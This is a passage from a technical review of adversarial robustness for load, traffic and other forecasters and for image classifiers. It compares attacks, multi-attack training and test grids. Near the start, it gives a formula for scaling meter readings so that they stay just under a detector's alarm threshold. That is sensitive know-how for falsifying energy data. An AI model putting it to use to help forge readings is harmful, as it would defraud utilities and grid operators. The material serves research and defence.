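The same study tried an attack on the forecast-error detector that needs no access to the forecaster. It assumes that multiplying the whole input by a constant multiplies the forecast by roughly the same constant. If the forecast is otherwise accurate, the attacker can then multiply every reading by

$$1\pm\frac{\tau-s}{\|y\|_2}$$

without an alarm, where τ is the alarm threshold, $s$ is a safety margin and $y$ holds the true future values. If a customer is about to use 500 kW in each of the next 12 hours, $\|y\|_2$ is 1,732. With a threshold of 400 and a negligible margin, the attacker can raise every reading by 23%. The attacker has to know the threshold and estimate future use, but needs no gradients. The result is a scaling attack like those of Tang and colleagues, applied to the whole window.

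| Data | MAE under PGD | MAE under scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.069 | 0.261 |
| River flow | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| Daily births | 379.5 | 922.4 |

The study reports that scaling caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. PGD hardly affected the birth forecasts, whose clean error was 379.1, and its error on river flow was below the listed clean error of 10.62. A search with access to the model should do at least as well as scaling, since it could start from the scaled window. PGD probably took steps that were too small or stopped too early. One of the step lengths used on the electricity data was 0.00001, so even 1,000 steps would move the input by no more than 0.01.

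A defender can guard against such failures by including scaled windows among PGD's starting points. The study ran the scaling attack only on the original forecasters, so it is not known whether training with the detector limit would have protected against it.

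## Is it better to train against several kinds of attack at once?

A simple scaling attack did more damage than PGD on road traffic, river flow and daily births data, so a defender who trained only against PGD might have prepared for the less damaging attack. A defender can train against both, but must then decide how much weight to give each attack family, and still won't know whether the protection extends to a family left out of training. Almost all the evidence on these questions comes from image classification, and very little comes from forecasting.

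### Average loss and worst-case loss

Suppose the defender trains against $K$ attack families, and family $k$ turns the training input $x_i$ into $x_i^{(k)}$. With $m$ training examples, the two main objectives are

$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{mK}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L\big(f(x_i^{(k)}),y_i\big),\qquad L_{\text{max}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{k}L\big(f(x_i^{(k)}),y_i\big)$$

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) credit both to 2019 work by Tramèr and Boneh.

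The best model can differ between the two objectives. For example, a forecaster might take a weighted average of two meter readings, with weight $w$ on the first and $1-w$ on the second. Without an attack, both readings are correct, so the clean error is zero for any $w$. One attack family adds 20 MW to the first reading and the other adds 10 MW to the second, so the forecast errors are $20w$ and $10(1-w)$ MW.

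| Weight on first meter | Squared error, first family | Squared error, second family | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 64 | 40 | 64 |
| 1/3 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

Average loss is lowest at $w$ = 0.2, and worst-case loss is lowest at $w$ = 1/3. Worst-case loss is a suitable measure when the attacker knows the forecaster and can use either family. Average loss makes more sense if the attacker's choice doesn't depend on the model. The defender can then weight the families by how likely they seem.

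The maximum in $L_{\text{max}}$ applies to each example separately. If scaling causes an error of 10 MW on Monday and 2 MW on Tuesday, and ramping does the reverse, each family has an average error of 6 MW, but the average of each day's larger error is 10 MW. Minimizing $L_{\text{max}}$ is the min-max objective from earlier, with a permitted set that contains every family's changes. The set doesn't include combinations, such as scaling a block of readings and then adding a ramp.

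Both objectives require an attack from every family on every example. Picking one family at random for each batch takes less computation and, on average, gives the same gradient as $L_{\text{avg}}$.

### How far single-attack training falls short on images

Researchers usually measure a classifier's robustness by its accuracy under attack. When there are several attacks, the strictest measure is union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every one of them. *S2O* (2026) notes that union accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under the most harmful attack. It can be much lower, because different attacks may fool the model on different images.

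In early work, including a 2020 paper by Maini and colleagues, researchers trained models on several known attacks at once. The ImageNet-UA benchmark (2019) added attacks that norms describe poorly, such as simulated snow and wood grain, to test how models handle attacks that the model designers hadn't foreseen. In 2023, MultiRobustBench tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026).

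Talluri also tested ten classifiers trained against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 percentage points below their L∞ accuracy, and their accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. (The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst norm, but that gap is 11.2 points in the paper's results.) The models were weakest against L1 attacks. These gaps depend on the budget chosen for each norm, and there is no natural way to match an L1 budget to an L∞ budget.

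Attacks not bounded by an Lp norm reduced accuracy more in experiments by Dai and colleagues. Their L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model classified 51% of images correctly under L∞ attack and 59% under L2 attack, but only 6% under StAdv, which shifts parts of the image slightly. Its union accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under every attack, was 1.3% over 12 attacks.

### What joint training gains and costs

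Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, compared ways of training against L∞ and L2 attacks together. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smaller of their two networks. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of the ten in CIFAR-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 L∞ | CIFAR-10 L2 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 L∞ | CIFAR-100 L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.3 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 60.1 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
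| Average loss over both norms | 85.6 | 39.5 | 61.3 | 56.4 | 16.8 | 33.2 |
| Multi Steepest Descent | 82.9 | 46.1 | 59.0 | 58.3 | 23.6 | 34.4 |
| *Generalist++* | 86.9 | 46.2 | 65.1 | 60.9 | 24.2 | 38.3 |

Training on the average loss improved accuracy under L2 attack and reduced it under L∞ attack by a similar amount. Multi Steepest Descent, which builds a single attack from steps under different norms, avoided most of that drop but lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 2 points. *Generalist++* trains one copy of the network against each norm, averages the copies' weights and periodically restarts each copy from the average. It had the best result in every column, so joint training doesn't have to lower clean accuracy compared with training on one norm.

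The paper's "union" score averages the model's accuracy under the two attacks, so it doesn't show how many images the model classifies correctly under both. True union accuracy remains low on harder data. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 18.2% over L1, L2 and L∞ attacks on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.9% and 15.2% for two earlier methods.

The choice between average and worst-case loss matters more when the attacks are less alike. Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models against L2, L∞, StAdv and ReColor, which alters an image's colours. The last row describes their own method, which is explained below.

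| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Average under four attacks (%) | Union accuracy (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 only | 91.2 | 36.3 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| Average loss | 87.8 | 54.5 | 30.4 | 51.6 |
| Worst-case loss | 84.3 | 54.2 | 37.4 | 61.1 |
| One random attack per batch | 86.3 | 54.3 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| Attacks added one at a time, with a penalty | 87.6 | 58.9 | 34.9 | 26.9 |

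Training on the worst-case loss gave union accuracy 7 points higher than training on the average loss, but clean accuracy 3.5 points lower. Average accuracy across the attacks was almost the same for both, so a defender who looked only at that average would have missed the difference. Choosing attacks at random gave about the same accuracy under attack as computing every attack, and took a quarter of the time.

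### Does adding a second family help against a third?

Every model in that comparison was trained on all four attacks, except the one trained only on L2. The same study's evidence on unseen attacks is mixed. When Dai and colleagues trained the L2-trained model further on L2 and StAdv with worst-case loss, accuracy under the unseen ReColor attack rose from 45% to 49%, but accuracy under the unseen L∞ attack fell from 28% to 13%. L∞ accuracy also fell in the four other versions they trained further at this stage.

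In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found similar conflicts among 21 attacks. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most attacks of other kinds, such as fog and blur, but training on most of those other attacks reduced robustness to norm-limited ones. They then added 18 attacks to the training set in six groups. Average accuracy over all the attacks rose steadily, but adding the fourth group slightly reduced accuracy on the still-unseen fifth. Much of the rise in the average came from attacks just added to the training set, so the gain against unseen attacks was smaller than the average suggests.

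### Adding attacks as they are discovered

A defender may learn of a new attack only after the model is in use. Retraining on everything takes time, while training further on the new attack alone can undo earlier protection. Dai and colleagues set two limits on the acceptable loss, a looser one for a grace period after a new attack appears and a stricter one afterward. Their method, regularized continual robust training, starts with one attack and adds later ones through short rounds of further training. Throughout, it adds a penalty to the loss. For each training input $x$, the penalty is

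$$R(x)=\max_{\delta\in S}\big\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\big\|_2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of the model's raw scores, one for each class, and $S$ contains the changes that the current training attack can make to $x$. The loss includes the average of $R$ over the training inputs, multiplied by a strength that the defender sets. The penalty discourages any change in the scores, even one that leaves the predicted class the same.

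The method rests on a theorem that bounds the difference between the model's losses under two attacks. The bound grows with how far each attack, including the unseen one, can move the scores. A penalty computed with the training attack might not reduce the unseen attack's effect, so the theorem is a reason to try the penalty but doesn't guarantee protection against attacks left out of training.

In the main experiment, the attacks arrived in the order L2, StAdv, L∞, ReColor. The first model trained for 100 passes through the data, and each update trained for ten. The penalty raised the first model's accuracy under StAdv, which it had not yet trained against, from 2% to 48%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.4%. The gain depends heavily on the penalty's strength. In a separate test at half the strength, accuracy rose only from 1% to 17% under StAdv and from 0.1% to 5.9% for the union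 of 12 attacks.

The penalty also reduced forgetting. Updating the model on StAdv alone cut its accuracy under L2 attack from 69.7% to 45.5% without the penalty, and from 69.8% to 62.2% with it. The best overall version also reused earlier attacks, choosing one for each batch with a probability proportional to the model's recent error under that attack.

Updating on all known attacks using worst-case loss without the penalty did as well by the end, with a union accuracy of 36.0% compared with 34.9% for the penalised version. Total training time was almost the same (26.8 and 26.9 hours), but clean accuracy was 4 points lower without the penalty. The penalised version was also much safer before the updates, and its three updates took 9.7 hours instead of 18.1, which is an advantage if attackers exploit the delay. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, training from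 scratch on all the attacks worked better than adding them one at a time.

Computing the penalty with random noise takes less computation. The noise improved protection against unseen attacks when used to train the first model, but often reduced union accuracy when used in the updates.

### Choosing the next attack with a bandit algorithm

A multi-armed bandit problem is like choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The player has to balance using the best machine so far against trying the others. Wang, Wei and colleagues treat each attack as a machine and choose one for every training step. The payout, or reward, has two parts:

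1. The attack's own progress. The method fits a line to the logarithm of the model's loss over recent uses of the attack. A faster fall gives a higher reward.
2. The effect on other attacks. When the loss under another attack changes between two of its uses, each attack used in between gets a share of the credit or blame.

The second part divides credit by how often each attack was used. For example, training might use scaling three times and random changes once, with the loss under ramping falling from 8 to 6 over those four steps. Scaling then gets ¾ × ln(8/6) = 0.22 and random changes get 0.07, even if the single step on random changes caused the entire drop.

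An attack $v$ with total reward $R_v$ then gets the score

$$\tilde R_v=e^{\alpha R_v}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_v}}$$

where $N_v$ counts its uses, $N$ counts all uses and α sets the influence of the reward. The square root favours neglected attacks. After 100 steps, it is 1.52 for an attack used four times and 0.43 for one used 50 times. The probability of choosing an attack is proportional to its score, multiplied by a weight that the defender can set.

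Classifiers already trained on one norm were trained for ten more passes on the 21 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the three norms accounted for half the total weight. The table gives the weighted average accuracy under attack, with standard deviations over five runs in brackets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Training | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | SVHN (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
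| Original model | 33.5 | 16.6 | 40.2 | – |
| Random attack each step | 51.4 (0.4) | 27.5 (0.5) | 55.9 (0.7) | 2,387 |
| Average over all attacks | 51.5 (0.2) | 27.4 (0.3) | 56.3 (0.4) | 47,241 |
| Bandit | 51.8 (0.4) | 28.0 (0.4) | 57.8 (0.7) | 2,408 |

Training on many attacks brought a large gain, and choosing them with the bandit added little. The bandit's lead over random selection was about four standard errors on SVHN but less than two on the other data sets. On CIFAR-10, making the choice of attack depend much less on the reward (α = 1 instead of 10) changed the average by 0.1 points. Averaging over all the attacks took 20 times as long as random selection and gave almost the same result, in line with the four-attack comparison by Dai and colleagues.

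The table also says nothing about the worst case. The bandit optimises a weighted average, and the main results give no union accuracy.

### Forecasting studies that mix attacks

No published forecasting study appears to train on several attack families, compare the result with training on each alone, and test all the models on a family left out of training. Tang and colleagues used three families to choose a load forecaster but trained each finalist on one. Galib and Bashyal used three gradient attacks but reported the results of training on each separately. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* trained only on PGD.

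The study of blocked weather inputs comes closest to training against several kinds of attack at once. Its training loss is an average-type objective over two attack goals, a high forecast and a low one, but both use the same family of attacks.

*QSTAformer* (2025) mixes several attacks on a power-grid model, but the model is a classifier that assesses whether the grid's voltage will remain stable, rather than a forecasting model. The study generates altered samples with PGD, FGSM with momentum and the optimisation-based Carlini–Wagner attack. It combines these with clean samples before splitting the combined data into training and test sets, so the test measures protection against the kinds of attack used in training.

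### What could carry over to forecasting

The linear forecaster gives a reason to expect some benefit from mixing families. Suppose family $k$ adds $c_k$ to the input or subtracts it, equally often, and appears in a share $p_k$ of the training examples. The penalty derived earlier becomes

$$\sum_k p_k\,(w^\top c_k)^2$$

Training therefore penalizes the model for responding to each family. An unseen attack that combines the families, $v=\sum_k a_kc_k$, can shift the forecast by at most $\sum_k|a_k||w^\top c_k|$. For example, training on changes to each of the last two hours separately helps against changes to both, but it need not help against changes to Monday's readings. Because the shares sum to 1, adding a family also weakens the penalty on the others.

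A defender should therefore choose attack families that act through different inputs. Adding FGSM to PGD with the same perturbation budget would not help a linear forecaster, because both attacks find the same worst-case change.

Random selection should also work for forecasting, since its average gradient matches that of $L_{\text{avg}}$ for any loss. It saves the most compute when the attacks require a search, because simple templates take almost no compute to apply. The families' strengths need more care, because under squared error one extreme ramp can outweigh everything else in the average. Wang, Wei and colleagues adjusted most of their attacks until the original CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under each was usually between 20% and 60%. Someone designing a forecaster could similarly adjust each family to raise the ordinary model's MAPE by about the same amount.

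The penalty Dai and colleagues use doesn't need class labels either. For a forecaster, it becomes the largest shift in the forecast, and for a linear forecaster under an L∞ budget it equals $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the Lasso penalty. It would also discourage responses to real changes in load, a drawback that tests on images don't measure.

Forecasting needs a substitute for union accuracy, because forecasts have errors of different sizes rather than being simply right or wrong. One option is the share of days on which the error stays below 10% under every attack.

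The conflict between norms may be milder in forecasting. Changing every one of $n$ inputs by ε gives an L2 norm of $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, which is 55ε for a CIFAR image (3,072 values), 13ε for a week of hourly loads (168 values) and 3.5ε for 12 readings. With fewer inputs, the changes allowed under different norms are more alike, so protection against attacks under one norm should carry over better to attacks under another. A forecaster that takes large weather maps as input is closer to the image case.

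Defences that depend on the structure of images are less likely to carry over to load forecasting. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cleans an image before classifying it, partly by averaging neighbouring pixels to smooth out small changes. It reports 26.45% higher average accuracy than adversarial training across different norms. Averaging neighbouring hours would also smooth out small, irregular changes to load readings, but it would not remove a block of eight doubled readings and might flatten a real evening peak.

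## How can a test show protection beyond the training attacks?

Even a model trained on a varied set of attacks has to be tested on other attacks to show that its protection extends to them. Most forecasting studies test a model only on the attack family it was trained on. It is more informative to train a model on each training attack, test each model against every test attack, and arrange the results in a grid.

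In a grid of test results, each row is a forecaster trained on one attack or mixture of attacks, each column is a test attack, and each cell gives that forecaster's error under that attack. The cells where the training and test attacks match show whether the training worked at all, and the other cells measure transfer to unseen attacks. A row for a forecaster trained without attacks shows how much damage each attack does when there is no protection.

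### Building the grid

The rows are comparable only if the forecasters have about the same clean error, because a model can gain robustness by responding less to all its inputs. The defender can adjust the strength of each training attack until the clean errors match, as they nearly did for the three load finalists.

A useful control row is the ordinary forecaster with every forecast lowered by a fixed percentage, chosen to match the clean error of the adversarially trained forecaster. If the trained forecaster does no better than this control, it may have learned only to lower its forecasts.

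A test can show how the selected model would handle an unfamiliar attack family only if some families play no part in selection. The defender can't use those families to train models, choose the strength or choose between rows. The whole family has to be held out, because a scaling factor of 1.5 is hardly unseen if factors of 1.2 and 2 guided the selection. The final results also need a period of data that selection didn't use, which the load study lacked. A defender with only a few families can hold out each in turn and repeat the selection.

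The columns should include attacks that raise the forecast and attacks that lower it, since an offset that helps against one kind hurts against the other. They should also cover several strengths, because the ranking of the rows can reverse between weak and strong attacks, as it did for the load forecasters. For attacks designed to steer the forecast toward a target, the cells should report both the error and the distance to that target, the two quantities that TARS combines. A forecaster trained only on changes that one detector misses should also be tested on larger changes.

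An attack that searches for harmful inputs has to search again for every row. On electricity data, an attack by Su and colleagues raised the mean squared error by an average of 26% when built for the model under test, but by only 8% when built for a different model.

### An average that hides a failure

The next table gives invented MAPE values, in percent, for three forecasters that use past loads and a temperature forecast. The defender used the four load attacks to choose between the two trained forecasters and held out the temperature attack.

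| Training attack | Clean | Weak scaling up | Strong scaling up | Ramp up | Strong scaling down | Altered temperature (held out) | Average of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 24 | 16 | 24 | 12 | 16.8 |
| Scaling up | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 31 | 11 | 13.0 |
| Scaling up and down | 6 | 8 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 13.6 |

Training on upward scaling gives the lowest average error over the five attacks, 13.0%. But three of the five raise the load readings, so the average mostly reflects resistance to upward attacks. Under strong downward scaling, the forecaster trained this way has an error of 31%, 7 points higher than with no defence.

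On the four load attacks, the forecaster trained in both directions has a lower average error than the ordinary forecaster (12.5% compared with 13.5%), and its error is no higher on any of them. A defender who tested only these attacks would choose it with some confidence. But its error under altered temperatures, shown in the held-out column, is 18%, compared with 12% for the ordinary forecaster, perhaps because it relies more on temperature.

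Comparing each cell with the ordinary forecaster's cell in the same column reveals both failures, which don't show in the averages. A report should therefore give the whole grid, or at least the worst of these differences.

### Passing a gradient test without being robust

A low error under PGD can mean that the model is robust or that the search failed to find a damaging input. PGD searches using gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes, and some models' response to small changes doesn't predict their response to larger ones.

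For example, a forecaster might round the last reading to the nearest 10 MW and repeat it. If the reading is 102 MW, the forecast is 100 MW. A tiny change to the reading doesn't change the forecast, so the gradient is zero and PGD, starting from the true reading, never moves. With a budget of 4 MW, the PGD test shows no damage. But an attacker who adds 4 MW raises the reading to 106 MW and the forecast to 110 MW. The forecast moves by 10 MW, compared with 4 MW without rounding.

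Adversarial training can encourage a similar failure in a network, because it rewards low error on whatever inputs the search finds. Misleading gradients lower this error as effectively as real insensitivity to attacks does.

The remedy is to include attacks that don't use gradients, the simplest of which are templates such as scaling. These are called black-box attacks when the attacker can see only the model's forecasts. If a black-box attack does more damage than PGD with the same budget, the PGD search was inadequate, as it probably was when a simple scaling attack did more damage.

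### What happened with pretrained forecasters

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* tested six pretrained forecasters on eight data sets, including electricity use, solar power, road traffic and daily births. The models made each forecast from the past 128 readings. None had adversarial training, and the study kept their weights fixed.

The attacker could change the most recent 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the readings. The largest change to each reading was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the variance of the input. The study averaged its results over all 16 combinations.

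Its error measure starts from the normalised mean absolute error (NMAE), the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. For an attack that aims only to cause error, the relative error deviation is

$$\text{RED}=\frac{\text{NMAE}_{\text{attacked}}-\text{NMAE}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{NMAE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. A RED of 0.5 means 50% more error than on clean input.

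PGD took 300 steps. The main black-box attack, SimBA, adds a small amount of a randomly chosen pattern to the input. If the forecast doesn't get worse, SimBA subtracts the pattern instead, and if that fails too, it leaves the input unchanged and picks another pattern. The table shows the study's RED figures averaged over the eight data sets.

| Forecaster | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.05 | 2.24 |
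| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Chronos | – | 0.43 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 1.35 |

Of the four models that PGD could attack, TimeMoE looks the most robust under PGD but ranks below UniTS and Moirai under SimBA. SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight data sets. If a tester keeps the more harmful attack for each data set, UniTS is the most robust, with an average RED of 0.47, and TimeMoE is second, with 0.77. PGD could not attack Chronos and TabPFN-TS because they sort values into bins, much like the rounding example.

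TimeMoE sends each input through a few of its many sub-networks, and the study suggests that switching between them probably disrupts the gradients. This is plausible, but the study doesn't report testing it. Running PGD from the inputs that SimBA found would be a good first test.

Black-box attacks can be weak too. A third attack, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing one reading at a time, and it was the least effective of the three. It was limited to 500 queries, and a full estimate for 128 readings takes at least 129 queries. ZOO could therefore make no more than three full estimates, while PGD used 300 exact gradients.

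RED can also mislead when comparing data sets, because a higher RED can accompany a much smaller error. TimeMoE's highest RED under SimBA was 1.60, on daily births, but its clean NMAE there was only 0.04, so the attack raised it to only about 0.10. On retail sales, the RED was 0.71, but the NMAE rose from 0.87 to about 1.5. A grid should therefore give the error itself beside any relative score.

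### Attacks that change each reading only once

Two attacks from 2026 should be among the test columns because older defences weren't designed for them. One, by Su and colleagues, gives each reading a single false value that stays the same in every overlapping window. The attack chooses the change to each reading by adding up the gradients from all the windows that contain that reading. Su and colleagues tested it on four ordinary forecasters and three data sets, changing each value by up to 10%.

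This requirement greatly changes the measured damage. The next table gives the increase in mean squared error for TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, on road-traffic data.

| Attack | Separate changes in each window | One change per reading |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 60% | 2.8% |
| Su and colleagues | – | 15.5% |

The usual attacks can assign conflicting changes to the same reading, so they greatly overstate what someone who alters a stored record once could do. Su and colleagues made the attacks consistent by picking one of the conflicting changes at random for each reading. This understates the danger, because the changes no longer work together. A tester has to search only among attacks that give each reading a single change.

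PGD scored lower than FGSM in the first column, which is another sign that the search was inadequate. PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so from a random start it often couldn't reach the far edge of the allowed range.

The attack uses the true outcomes and readings that arrive after the one it changes. It therefore suits an attacker who edits a complete record, and is a demanding test for a live system. Su and colleagues tested no adversarially trained forecasters and left defences to future work.

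### Attacks that wait for the right moment

The attacker in *INTARG* works on live data, sees only the most recent part and acts at fewer than 10% of time steps. The forecaster is a convolutional network that predicts household power use one minute ahead. A second model gives a range for each prediction, and the attack begins when that range is unusually wide compared with recent ranges. Many attacks occurred during peak demand.

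At the attacked steps, the RMSE was up to 2.42 times as high as under an attack without selective timing. This figure probably exaggerates the benefit of waiting, because these steps may have been hard to forecast anyway. The study describes a wide range as a sign of confidence, but it also explains that ranges widen when demand is volatile. It doesn't report the error at the attacked steps without an attack.

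The effect of the budget suggests the same. On one data set, tripling the FGSM budget raised the RMSE at the chosen moments only from 0.253 to 0.297, while the RMSE under the unselective attack rose from 0.117 to 0.237. Extending these trends back to a budget of zero gives roughly 0.23 and 0.06, so most of the difference between the two RMSEs may have been present before any attack.

A defender's test should compare clean and attacked error at the same time steps. It should also report the attacked steps separately, because an attack that triples the error 10% of the time raises the overall average by only 20%. For attacks that treat each window separately, the tester can estimate the worst case from results already in the grid by averaging the added error over the tenth of windows where it is largest, though few real attackers could pick those windows so accurately.

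*INTARG* tested an attack detector, which did worse against the selective attack. It did not test an adversarially trained forecaster, so it is unknown whether adversarial training protects against either of these two attacks.

### Finding the smallest harmful change

Even with several strengths, a grid can miss what happens between and beyond them. An alternative is to search for the smallest change that does a set amount of harm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, did this for image classifiers, where harm means a wrong label. They ran several attacks on each image and kept the smallest successful change, $d(x)$. The share of images that survive a budget of ε is then

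$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of images with } d(x)>\varepsilon}{\text{number of images}}$$

Plotting this for every ε gives a curve instead of a single score, and the curves of two models can cross. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 classifiers of small photographs at ten L2 budgets, 17 moved at least five places. The model that ranked first under L∞ attacks, the kind it had trained on, came 16th under L2 attacks.

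Testing with several attacks makes it less likely that one attack's failure will be mistaken for robustness. Scionis and colleagues chose their combinations of attacks using 17 defended models, then checked them on 13 others, where they worked almost as well. At the usual L2 budget, one of the 13 classified 20.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 15.5% under the new combination. At the usual L∞ budget, however, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger on most of the 13.

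More searching can only lower a model's curve, so a tester can reject a new defence after a short search if its curve is already below that of a thoroughly tested defence. However, all the attacks in these combinations use gradients, so they can fail the way PGD did on TimeMoE. Scionis and colleagues note that black-box attacks could be added.

This evidence comes only from images, but the measure is easy to adapt to forecasting, where harm could mean moving the forecast by 10%. In the earlier example with three load readings, raising the forecast by that much before the model is trained on attacks requires inflating the first reading by 17% or the second by 37%. After that training, it requires inflating the first by 61% or the second by 17%. The smallest sufficient forgery is 17% both times, so the training adds no protection against an attacker who can choose which reading to forge.
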